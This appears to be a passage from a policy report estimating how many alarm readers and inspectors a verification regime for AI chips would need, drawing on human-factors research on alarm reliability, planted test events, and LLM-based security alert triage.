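In *Effects of Workload and Likelihood Information on Human Response to Alarm Signals*, Bustamante and Bliss (2005) gave 30 students a set of simulated flying tasks and interrupted them with engine alarms. Each student did one session with identical alarms and another with two kinds of alarm. Each session had 100 alarms, 18 of them real, and the students knew how reliable each kind was.

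| Alarm | Real | False | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical alarms | 18 | 82 | 18% |
| Two kinds: red "DANGER" | 14 | 2 | 88% |
| Two kinds: yellow "WARNING" | 4 | 80 | 5% |

With the graded alarms, students answered 80% of the real alarms, up from 56%, and 27% of the false ones, down from 54%. They therefore caught about four more real problems per session while answering about a third fewer alarms. The improvement on real alarms was larger when the students were busy. The simulated system used the same sensor information as before and only added a second threshold.

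The drawback is that people miss real events that get the weaker label. Bustamante and Bliss did not report responses to each kind of alarm separately, but their averages imply that students answered nearly all the red alarms and about a quarter of the yellow ones. If so, the students missed about three of the four real problems labeled "WARNING."

Ignoring the yellow alarms was sensible under the experiment's scoring, because a student gained by answering an alarm only if the chance that it was real exceeded one in seven, and for yellow alarms the chance was one in 20. Whoever sets the second threshold is therefore deciding which real events people will probably miss. An inspectorate should make that decision openly and consider the consequences of a missed theft.

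*Fault diagnosis with multi-state alarms in a nuclear power control simulator* (2012) reports a similar experiment with 60 students, who ran a simple process simulator while watching for two kinds of fault. One version of the system showed "OK" or "Alarm," and half the alarms were real. The other added a "Warning" that was real only 10% of the time, so 90% of the remaining alarms were real. Students were scored on how well they decided which alarms for the first fault deserved a response, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They scored 0.47 with the two-state version and 0.92 with the three-state version.

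The experiment's design produced much of that difference. With the two-state alarm, students had no information to tell real alarms from false ones before they responded, so a score near 0.5 was expected. The benefit was smaller once they had opened an alarm and could read the instruments. Diagnosis scores rose from 0.92 to 0.97 for the first fault and from 0.66 to 0.76 for the second, which was harder to diagnose.

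The graded alarms also changed what students checked, since they tended not to respond to a "Warning." When only the first fault had graded alarms, students often didn't confirm whether that fault had occurred, which made alarms for the second fault harder to judge. Someone who skips a low-ranked location alarm may similarly miss information that would help them interpret a tamper alarm from the same chip.

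Both experiments used labels with known, accurate probabilities. Nobody could supply such probabilities for AI chips, because nobody knows how common tampering is. An inspectorate could still rank alarms by how much evidence supports them, without stating a probability of theft. For example, a chip that fails an integrity check and also stops confirming its location could rank above one that replied slowly once.

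### Planted test events

Airports test security screeners with a system called threat image projection, which inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a passenger's bag, typically for 1% to 4% of bags. When a screener reports something suspicious, the system immediately reveals whether it was a test. The tests make threats seem less rare and measure how well each screener is doing.

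Experiments suggest that planted targets help people find real ones. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), students searched for a letter that was usually absent. Some sessions included extra screens that always contained a target and were followed by feedback. In an eye-tracking experiment, 32 students found 75.6% of the ordinary targets in sessions with planted ones and 68.0% in sessions without. The planted targets reduced misses by about a quarter, with no measurable rise in false alarms.

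The benefit was limited to the kinds of target that Becker and colleagues planted. When students searched for two letters but only one was planted, they got no better at finding the other. Eye tracking showed that planted targets led students to look first at shapes resembling the letter planted most often, but not to examine more of the screen, which may explain why the benefit was limited. An inspectorate that planted only broken seals might therefore not help its inspectors notice forged ones.

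Planted targets can also make people more willing to say "yes" without making them better at telling targets from harmless items. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) tested two ways of using the same amount of staff time on simplified images. In one, two people independently searched every image. In the other, one person searched each image, and the time saved went on planted targets, which raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%. With the second method, people found more of the real targets but also raised more false alarms, and the study found no convincing evidence that they had become better at telling the difference. Only seven pairs of searchers took part in each experiment, so the study could have missed a modest benefit.

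Earlier work points to the same trade-off. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways to reduce misses of rare targets. Only bursts in which targets were frequent and people got feedback worked, and these also raised false alarms. The extra false alarms may be acceptable in seal inspections if a colleague can quickly re-examine a doubtful seal, but less so if each report shuts down part of a data center.

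The largest study of planted tests at work is by Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*. They analyzed about 1.2 million tests of 728 screeners at a European airport over four years and compared the results with covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher on planted images had nearly 50% higher odds of passing a covert test. The study does not show that planted images improved detection, because it had no group of screeners who worked without them.

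Screeners caught 79% of the items in the covert tests, a smaller share than of the planted images. Their scores on planted images rose over the four years, which could reflect greater skill or growing familiarity with the images. The airport used two libraries of about 1,000 images each, with four views of each threat, and replaced at least 10% of the images each year. The average screener had about 690 tests a year. If the two libraries had no threats in common, that screener would have seen each threat about 1.4 times a year, which is often enough to start recognizing some of them.

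Some tests also look fake. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), 51 screeners rated 600 planted images, and 34% contained a visible flaw or an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% when the threat was among loose items in a tray and 8% when it was in a bag. Staff who learn to spot bad tests may score well without being any better at finding real threats.

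Another risk of feedback is that a screener who reports a suspicious shape and learns that it was not a test may wrongly conclude that the bag is safe. Buser and colleagues recommend adding frequent covert tests with real objects, partly so that screeners don't assume that every threat is a planted image.

Sending test alarms to people who read alarms from AI chips would be fairly easy. If someone receives 90 false alarms a day, adding ten test alarms would make a tenth of their alarms worth pursuing. Their workload would rise by at least 11%, and by more if test alarms took longer to check than the others. Following up on a test would also have to produce a convincing result. If it ends with a site manager saying, "That was only a test," the people reading the alarms learn that alarms are harmless.

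Planted seals are harder to arrange, because staff at the site may find out and warn the inspector. Each inspector would also encounter too few of them to be judged individually. Buser and colleagues found that a rough comparison between screeners took about 100 tests per person. If the same applied to seals, an inspector who made 25 visits a year and met two planted seals on each would need two years to reach 100. Pooled results could show sooner how well the team as a whole was doing.

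### Staffing, shifts and recorded reasons

Adding staff mainly helps by leaving people time to check alarms, and that time seemed to matter for both Manzey's students and hospital nurses. The cost is mostly wages, though each person would also get fewer alarms and so have fewer chances to see a real one.

Shorter periods of watching can prevent some misses. According to CASRA's *Science Security* (2018), a newsletter from a Swiss aviation security research center, one study of airport screeners found that detection began to fall after ten minutes when the workload was high. The drop was only 2% at first but grew faster as the shift went on. Breaks can restore performance in this kind of task. At the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, screeners rotated among four checkpoint positions about every 20 minutes.

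That schedule suits people who watch a constant stream of images, but someone who reads a list of alarms can pause without missing anything. The schedule also requires other useful work for people to do between turns at the images. If each person spends a quarter of the shift on images, a post that is always staffed needs four people who can each do all four jobs.

Rotation could also help when one alarm reader has stopped checking alarms. If readers swap sites every week, an alarm that continues or recurs will soon reach someone who checks it. But readers would know each site less well, and experienced nurses seem to rely on that kind of knowledge when they decide which alarms can wait.

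Having a second person repeat a check may help less than expected. Chen and Howe cite an experiment in which both searchers tended to miss the same rare targets, and Becker and colleagues describe the evidence on double reading as mixed. A second check would probably catch more if it used different evidence, such as an integrity check of the chip behind the seal.

Another option is to require staff to record a reason for every alarm they close. A supervisor could then spot careless habits, such as entering "maintenance" on a day with no maintenance. There seems to be no direct evidence on whether such a rule reduces misses. The nearest evidence comes from Moosmann and colleagues, who tested security analysts and found that they often could not explain their correct decisions. A log of decisions alone would have hidden this weakness.

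The rule could also create the overload it is meant to guard against. If writing a reason added 30 seconds to a 45-second check, an operator could close only 48 alarms an hour instead of 80. A lone operator who receives 60 alarms an hour would go from being busy three-quarters of the time to falling further behind every hour. A menu of standard reasons would be faster, but people in a hurry might pick the first one on the list. An inspectorate could limit the extra work by requiring a written reason only for tamper alarms and repeated failures, and by letting staff close groups of related alarms with one explanation.

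### Automated triage

Software can close alarms before anyone sees them. *CORTEX* (2025) describes a system that imitates analysts' past decisions to close harmless security alerts and escalate critical ones, reportedly with few missed attacks. But some of those decisions were wrong, and if tired analysts closed real alerts, the software could learn to do the same.

Newer systems use large language models (LLMs) to look up evidence and decide whether an alert is harmless. Three studies from 2026 report very different error rates. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* tested several models on alerts that came with a recording of network traffic. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues used 1,247 alerts from a replayed four-day attack and made the software search for its own evidence. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* added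 an LLM as a final filter after other software had combined related events into alerts. Some of the table's figures for Tsegai's team are derived from their published scores.

| Study and system | Attack alerts wrongly closed | Harmless alerts correctly closed |
|---|---|---|
| *Before You Hand Over the Wheel*, Claude 4.5 Sonnet | None | 46 of 50 |
| *Before You Hand Over the Wheel*, GPT-4o-mini | Not given here | 32 of 50 |
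| Tsegai and colleagues, best of five common designs | 40.4% | Over 99% |
| Tsegai and colleagues, their own design | 3.1% | About 99% |
| *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* | 21 to 31 of 59 | About 90% |

The need to search for evidence may explain much of the gap between the first study and the second. Tsegai and colleagues found that software often closed alerts because a search returned nothing. One common design closed 98.6% of attack alerts when its searches returned nothing, but only 30.3% when at least one search returned a record. An empty result may mean that the software looked in the wrong place. Closing alerts for this reason would be a serious weakness in safeguards for AI chips, because a stolen chip that has stopped reporting also produces no new records.

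Their own design requires stronger evidence to close an alert than to escalate it. One part of the system gathers evidence and proposes a decision. A second part challenges the proposal without seeing the reasoning behind it, and a third decides or asks for more evidence. This separation seems to matter. One of the common designs had the same model review its own work, which corrected 16 wrong decisions but turned 79 right ones into errors. The new design sent 18.4% of alerts to analysts, compared with 8.5% to 14.0% for the others. Most of the increase was justified, since 18% of the alerts in the test came from the attack.

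The 3.1% miss rate may not hold elsewhere. Tsegai and colleagues tested their design on the same alerts they had used to diagnose the other designs' mistakes. The attack was also unusually easy to separate from normal activity, because two detection rules produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and no harmless ones. Escalating every alert from those two rules would have caught about 98% of the attack alerts. Nobody would have known that in advance, but the sample is still a poor guide to attacks that resemble ordinary work. On the other hand, most of the results come from GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, and newer models may make fewer mistakes.

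*Dynamic Reasoning* shows that filtering out false alerts can also hide real attacks. The filter cut false alerts from about 33 a day to about three, but it also removed every alert for 12 to 17 of the 39 attacks that the alerts had originally covered. When a person skips an alert, it stays in the queue for someone else, but an alert that software closes may never be reviewed.

Direct evidence on whether analysts trust such filters too much is lacking, but the earlier results on reliance and on computer aids for mammograms are concerning. Spot checks would seldom expose a poor filter. If one alert in 10,000 came from an attack and the filter missed 40% of attacks, a supervisor who reviewed 1,000 closed alerts would have only about a 4% chance of finding a missed attack.

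Planted tests would reveal the problem much sooner. If the supervisor ran 100 realistic attacks through the same filter, the filter would close the alarms for about 40 of them. An inspectorate could run this test before it relied on a filter and again after each software update. It could also exempt some alarms, such as those from tamper sensors, from automatic closure if they were few enough for people to check.

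### When a site benefits from false alarms

A company under inspection could gain from frequent false alarms, because they take up staff time and make staff less likely to believe real ones. Widening the limits or closing more alarms automatically could then give the least scrutiny to the site with the most false alarms.

Planted tests would remain useful as long as the inspectorate controlled them and the company did not know when they would occur. Checks that don't rely on the company's explanation, such as a repeated integrity check or an unannounced visit, would also remain useful. Recorded reasons would help staff notice when one site kept giving the same excuse. Extra staff would help too, but only until false alarms increased to match.

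The inspectorate could also treat a high number of false alarms as grounds for a visit. Some honest companies with faulty sensors would then face extra inspections, but inspectors could have the sensors repaired during those visits.

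## How many alarms inspectors of AI chips could handle

No inspectorate for AI chips has kept logs, so the best available answer is the worked case below, which uses assumed inputs. In it, two alarm readers on duty around the clock could check every alarm from 100,000 governed chips, but only about one alarm in 10,000 would be real. To make one in ten real, the inspectorate would have to cut false alarms from 50,000 a year to 45.

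### The assumptions

| Input | Assumed value | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Governed chips | 100,000 | About the number NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence covers |
| False alarms | 0.5 per chip a year | Similar in size to published failure rates for AI chips |
| Real tamper alarms | 5 a year | A guess |
| Time for triage | 10 minutes on average | A guess that allows for a look at the records and sometimes a phone call |
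| Spread of triage times | Exponential, with many short checks and a few long ones | A standard assumption that keeps the arithmetic simple |

The false alarm rate has some basis in data. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a cluster of that size at Meta would have a failure every 18 minutes, or about 0.29 per GPU a year. Many of those failures would not set off a tamper alarm, but late software updates and slow networks would add false alarms. A daily check that wrongly fails one time in 730 would also produce 0.5 false alarms per chip a year.

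The number of real alarms is the weakest input, and it leaves out any tampering that the sensors miss.

### Whether readers would have time

At these rates, 137 alarms arrive each day, or 5.7 an hour. A reader who takes ten minutes per alarm can check six an hour, so one reader working alone would be busy 95% of the time. By the queue formula given earlier, the average alarm would wait more than three hours, and about one in eleven would wait more than eight hours. With two readers, the average wait would fall to about three minutes.

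A three-hour wait may do little harm if a field inspector needs days to reach the site. It matters more if the person reading the alarms could ask someone to lock a door or stop a truck. The backlog itself could also do harm, because busy people are more likely to ignore unreliable alarms. If only one person reads the alarms, a 6% rise in their number would make the queue grow without limit.

Keeping one person reading alarms around the clock takes 8,760 hours a year. If each employee works about 1,750 hours, one post needs five people and two posts need ten. The Congressional Budget Office expects the Chip Security Act to require ten people at BIS, the US export control office, for work that does not include reading alarms. Chip owners could do much of the triage during the grace period in the draft law, though some of them would then be checking alarms about thefts they had committed.

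The workload of 137 alarms a day is just within the 144 a day that the process industries consider acceptable for one operator. But at ten minutes each, 144 alarms would take 24 hours to triage. An inspectorate that adopted the limit without measuring its own triage times could stay within it and still have a lone reader who never caught up.

Some alarms would probably take far longer than ten minutes. In a training job on about 32,000 GPUs, Salpekar and colleagues at Meta recorded 37 interruptions from numerical errors or silently corrupted data, about 5.5% of all interruptions. Engineers took several hours to several days to find the causes. If 5.5% of chip alarms took four hours each and the rest took ten minutes, the average would be about 23 minutes, and alarms would arrive faster than two readers could handle them. Staff could save time by investigating related alarms together, since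 Meta traced all 37 interruptions to seven machines.

If a late update at one large site set off 500 alarms at once, two readers would need more than three days to clear the backlog. Together they can check 12 alarms an hour, while 5.7 new ones would arrive each hour from other sites. Closing all 500 with one explanation would be much faster, but it would also hide a theft at that site.

### Whether readers would believe the alarms

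With 5 real alarms and 50,000 false ones, the PPV, or share of alarms that are real, is 0.01%. A team of ten that received 137 alarms a day would see a real one about every ten weeks. Each member would see one every two years on average, and might not recognize it.

An inspectorate can work backward from the PPV it wants to a limit on false alarms per chip:

false alarms allowed per chip = (real alarms / number of chips) × (1 − PPV) / PPV

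The table applies this to the five real alarms a year in the worked case.

| PPV | False alarms allowed a year | Per chip a year | One false alarm per chip every |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.00005 | 20,000 years |
| 30% | 12 | 0.00012 | 8,600 years |
| 10% | 45 | 0.00045 | 2,200 years |
| 1% | 495 | 0.005 | 200 years |
| 0.01% | 50,000 | 0.5 | 2 years |

A sensor that depends on network delays and punctual updates is unlikely to go off by mistake only once in 2,200 years. Better sensors would help, but even a hundredfold cut in false alarms would leave 500 a year and a PPV of 1%.

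If the inspectorate instead used planted tests to bring the share of alarms worth pursuing to 10%, it would need about 5,550 tests a year, or 15 a day. The extra work would overload one reader, but two readers would be busy only a little over half the time. Producing 15 convincing fake thefts a day would be much harder than finding the time to check them.

Answering every alarm can still be worthwhile at a PPV of 0.01%. At that rate, one alarm in 10,000 is real, and checking 10,000 alarms at ten minutes each takes about 1,670 hours, or roughly one employee's working year. If a missed theft costs more than that year of work, as the loss of a rack of AI servers easily could, the inspectorate should want every alarm checked. But each reader would have to keep checking carefully after thousands of false alarms. If readers answered only 0.01% of alarms, to match the PPV, they would check five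 a year and catch a real one about once in 2,000 years.

### What a second check would leave

The remaining option is to put a second check between the alarm and the field inspector. If this check let through 95% of real alarms and only 0.1% of false ones, about 4.75 real cases and 50 false ones would be left each year. That is about 55 cases, or roughly one a week, with a PPV of 8.7%.

If two inspectors spend three days on each case, the visits would take about 330 person-days a year, or the work of one and a half full-time inspectors who each spend 220 days a year on visits. The inspectorate would use about 70 person-days for each real case it reached, so the visits would be worthwhile if a theft did more harm than losing that much inspection time.

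Inspectors would also be more likely to notice tampering on these visits than on routine ones, because tampering would be more common on them. If they missed 16% of cases, as people did at 10% prevalence in Wolfe and colleagues' experiment, they would recognize about four of the 4.75 real cases they visited each year.

Most of the benefit disappears under strict probability matching, because staff would visit only about five of the 55 cases and reach 0.4 real ones a year, or one every two and a half years. If inspectors had to visit every case, they would reach all 4.75 real cases a year. But that rule might shift the problem back to the readers, who may start to look for reasons to close alarms if they know that each escalation takes six person-days.

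Readers also have to run the second check on every alarm, including those they don't believe. Software could run it before anyone sees the alarm, which would reduce the readers' work from 137 alarms a day to about one a week. But the software would discard 5% of real alarms before a person saw them. That is only one every four years, so the inspectorate would need planted tests to learn whether the true figure was 5% or 50%.

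Letting through only 0.1% of false alarms would be hard. Meta's tool for diagnosing stalled training jobs identified the faulty server in 97.8% of about 1,500 failures that engineers caused deliberately. Finding a faulty server is a different task from ruling out tampering, but a second check with the same error rate would let through 2.2% of false alarms, or 1,100 a year, and the PPV would be 0.4%.

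Dead chips are a particular problem because rerunning an integrity check can't distinguish them from stolen ones. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites IBM's hardware failure rates of 2% to 5% a month in its AI systems, and many of the faults needed repair by the vendor. If one false alarm in 100 came from a chip that never answered again, a remote check would leave 500 false cases a year unresolved. To clear them without a visit, the inspectorate would need physical evidence, such as the manufacturer's confirmation that it had received and examined the broken chip.

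### Changing the assumptions

The next table changes one assumption at a time. "Readers on duty" is the smallest number that keeps the average wait below ten minutes, and "cases" are the alarms that remain after the second check. The lower false alarm rate comes from Meta's Llama 3 training run. According to *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), that run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on up to 16,384 GPUs, or about 0.17 per GPU a year.

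| Change | Alarms a day | Readers on duty | Cases a year | PPV of cases | Person-days of visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 137 | 2 | 55 | 8.7% | 330 |
| 0.17 false alarms per chip | 47 | 1 | 22 | 22% | 130 |
| 2 false alarms per chip | 548 | 5 | 205 | 2.3% | 1,230 |
| One real alarm every two years | 137 | 2 | 50 | 0.9% | 300 |
| 50 real alarms a year | 137 | 2 | 98 | 49% | 590 |
| 30 minutes per triage | 137 | 5 | 55 | 8.7% | 330 |
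| Second check passes 1% of false alarms | 137 | 2 | 505 | 0.9% | 3,030 |
| 1 million chips, 50 real alarms | 1,370 | 11 | 548 | 8.7% | 3,290 |

The number of real alarms has almost no effect on the readers' workload, but the PPV of the cases rises from 0.9% to 49% as that number increases. An inspectorate could therefore plan its staffing fairly well from a few months of false alarms, but it might need years to learn how likely its alarms were to be real.

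The quality of the second check affects the number of visits most. If it lets through 1% of false alarms instead of 0.1%, inspectors must make nine times as many visits to find the same number of thefts. Spending on this check would probably save more than spending the same amount on readers.

One million chips would need at least ten readers on duty, because nine could not keep up. Each of the ten would be as busy as the lone reader in the original case, but because they share a queue, alarms would wait an average of 17 minutes instead of more than three hours. An eleventh reader would cut the wait to about four minutes. Keeping eleven readers on duty would take about 55 employees.

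A worldwide system could be larger still. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, estimates that data centers hold millions to tens of millions of AI chips. Monitoring ten million chips at the original rates would require at least 96 readers on duty, which would take about 480 employees. Software would almost certainly have to do most of the triage at that scale.

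### What proposals for AI verification say

Researchers have proposed many ways to check whether countries are keeping to an agreement on AI. There seems to be no published estimate of how many alarm readers or inspectors such a system would need, but some proposals address false alarms.

The most direct discussion is Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI. The draft describes how rival countries could monitor each other's data centers under an agreement. When a check fails, the cause could be cheating, a random hardware error or a mistake in the monitoring software, and the result doesn't show which. If the monitoring country treated every technical bug as a violation, the agreement would "quickly collapse under false positives." If it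 accepted malfunction as an excuse too easily, a cheater could use that excuse.

Cankaya proposes testing the system beforehand to learn what typically causes false positives. The countries would also agree on a series of steps for investigating a failure, with more disclosure at each step, that always ends by attributing the failure to technical error or malice. The draft does not cover the details of these investigations, partly because they are political. The AI chip case above allows ten minutes of triage and three days on site for this investigative work.

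The draft also relies on deterrence. Cheating isn't worthwhile if the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty is greater than the expected gain. In the worked example, inspectors who visited every case would reach 95% of the thefts that set off an alarm, so the penalty would need to be only slightly larger than the gain. With strict matching, they would reach about 8%, and the penalty would need to be 12 times the gain.

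Repeated cheating is more likely to be caught, as Cankaya points out, because a cheater who wants to stay hidden has to succeed every time. Even if each alarm had only an 8% chance of leading to a visit, someone who carried out ten thefts, each with its own alarm, would have a 58% chance of drawing at least one. This assumes that inspectors choose cases at random. If they had learned to ignore one site, ten thefts there might be no more likely to draw a visit than one.

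Cankaya also suggests a budget for faults, which the countries would agree on in advance and which would raise suspicion if exceeded. The budget is meant to stop the monitoring country's equipment from leaking secrets through deliberate faults, but an inspectorate could set a similar one for false alarms at each site. In the worked case, a site with 1,000 chips would produce about 500 false alarms a year, and on average one every two years would survive the second check. If false alarms were independent, about one honest site in 70 would have three or more surviving alarms in a year. A limit of two surviving alarms a year would therefore single out unusual sites while accusing few honest ones by chance.

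Cankaya wants to eliminate manual inspection wherever possible, to protect secrets and because the system would screen millions of computing jobs a day. But if software screened one million jobs a day and wrongly flagged one in 100,000, people would still have to investigate ten false alarms a day, or 3,650 a year.

Other proposals are more favorable to site visits. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) classes them as deployable now, but warns that they take a lot of labor and can't provide continuous monitoring. It also cites a framework for auditing AI whose highest level includes short-notice inspections and monitoring designed to detect active deception. The framework describes that level as "not yet technically and organizationally feasible."

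In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) suggest that inspectors look for chip tampering during periodic visits, and that an agreement could also allow short-notice visits or station inspectors at a site permanently. One precedent they cite is New START, a nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia that provided for 18 on-site inspections a year. The worked case would require 55, about three times as many. If an agreement on chips allowed only 18 and inspectors picked from the 55 cases at random, they would reach on average between one and two real cases a year, instead of 4.75.

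Countries may accept more visits to data centers than to missile bases. Harack and colleagues argue that an inspector who walks through a data center would see little beyond the building's layout, the hardware and its connections, which are what the inspector came to check. A short-notice visit could still be expensive for a cloud company if it had to shut down servers.

Tamper-sensing enclosures are a larger unknown. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, list the design and manufacture of tamper-proof server enclosures among the open problems, so no one knows how often they would raise false alarms in working data centers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says tampering should be easy to check for if the chips reliably show signs of it.

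Baker and colleagues also describe six largely independent ways to verify an agreement, including security features in the chips, separate monitoring devices and whistleblower programs. They intend these as backups for one another, but some could also serve as the second check. For example, a power meter reading that shows a rack still drawing its usual load is evidence that doesn't depend on the chip's own software. It would be weak evidence that no single chip is missing, but stronger evidence that the whole rack is still there.

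### Why there is no single cut-off

Existing studies don't establish a PPV below which people stop responding, partly because they cover such different conditions. In Bliss and colleagues' best-known experiment, 25% to 75% of alarms were true, and Manzey and colleagues went down to 10%. The worked case starts at 0.01%, a thousand times lower than 10%.

Professionals respond to some alarms even at a very low PPV. The ward nurses whom Bonafide and colleagues filmed answered alarms when only about 1% called for action, and analysts at the Illinois computing center caught attacks at a PPV of about 0.01%, the same as in the worked case. But the nurses knew their patients, and the analysts trusted some rules more than others. People who read alarms from AI chips might have neither advantage.

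How people respond to a given PPV also depends on their workload. Manzey's students usually kept checking alarms at a PPV of 10% if they had time, but when they were busier they did so at 30% and not at 10%. A cautious inspectorate could use 10% as a rough planning target for readers who have spare time and a quick, reliable check, and 30% for busier readers. In the worked case, the second check almost reaches 10%. To reach 30%, it would have to let through only about 11 false alarms a year instead of 50.

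Between 0.01% and 10%, an inspectorate would have to measure how its own staff respond. It could plant test alarms and compare the share each reader pursued in quiet and busy months, or before and after a change to the sensors. With 100 tests in each period, it would usually detect a fall in a reader's response rate from 90% to 75%. Detecting a fall from 90% to 85% would take about 700 tests in each period, so the inspectorate would have to pool the results of several readers.
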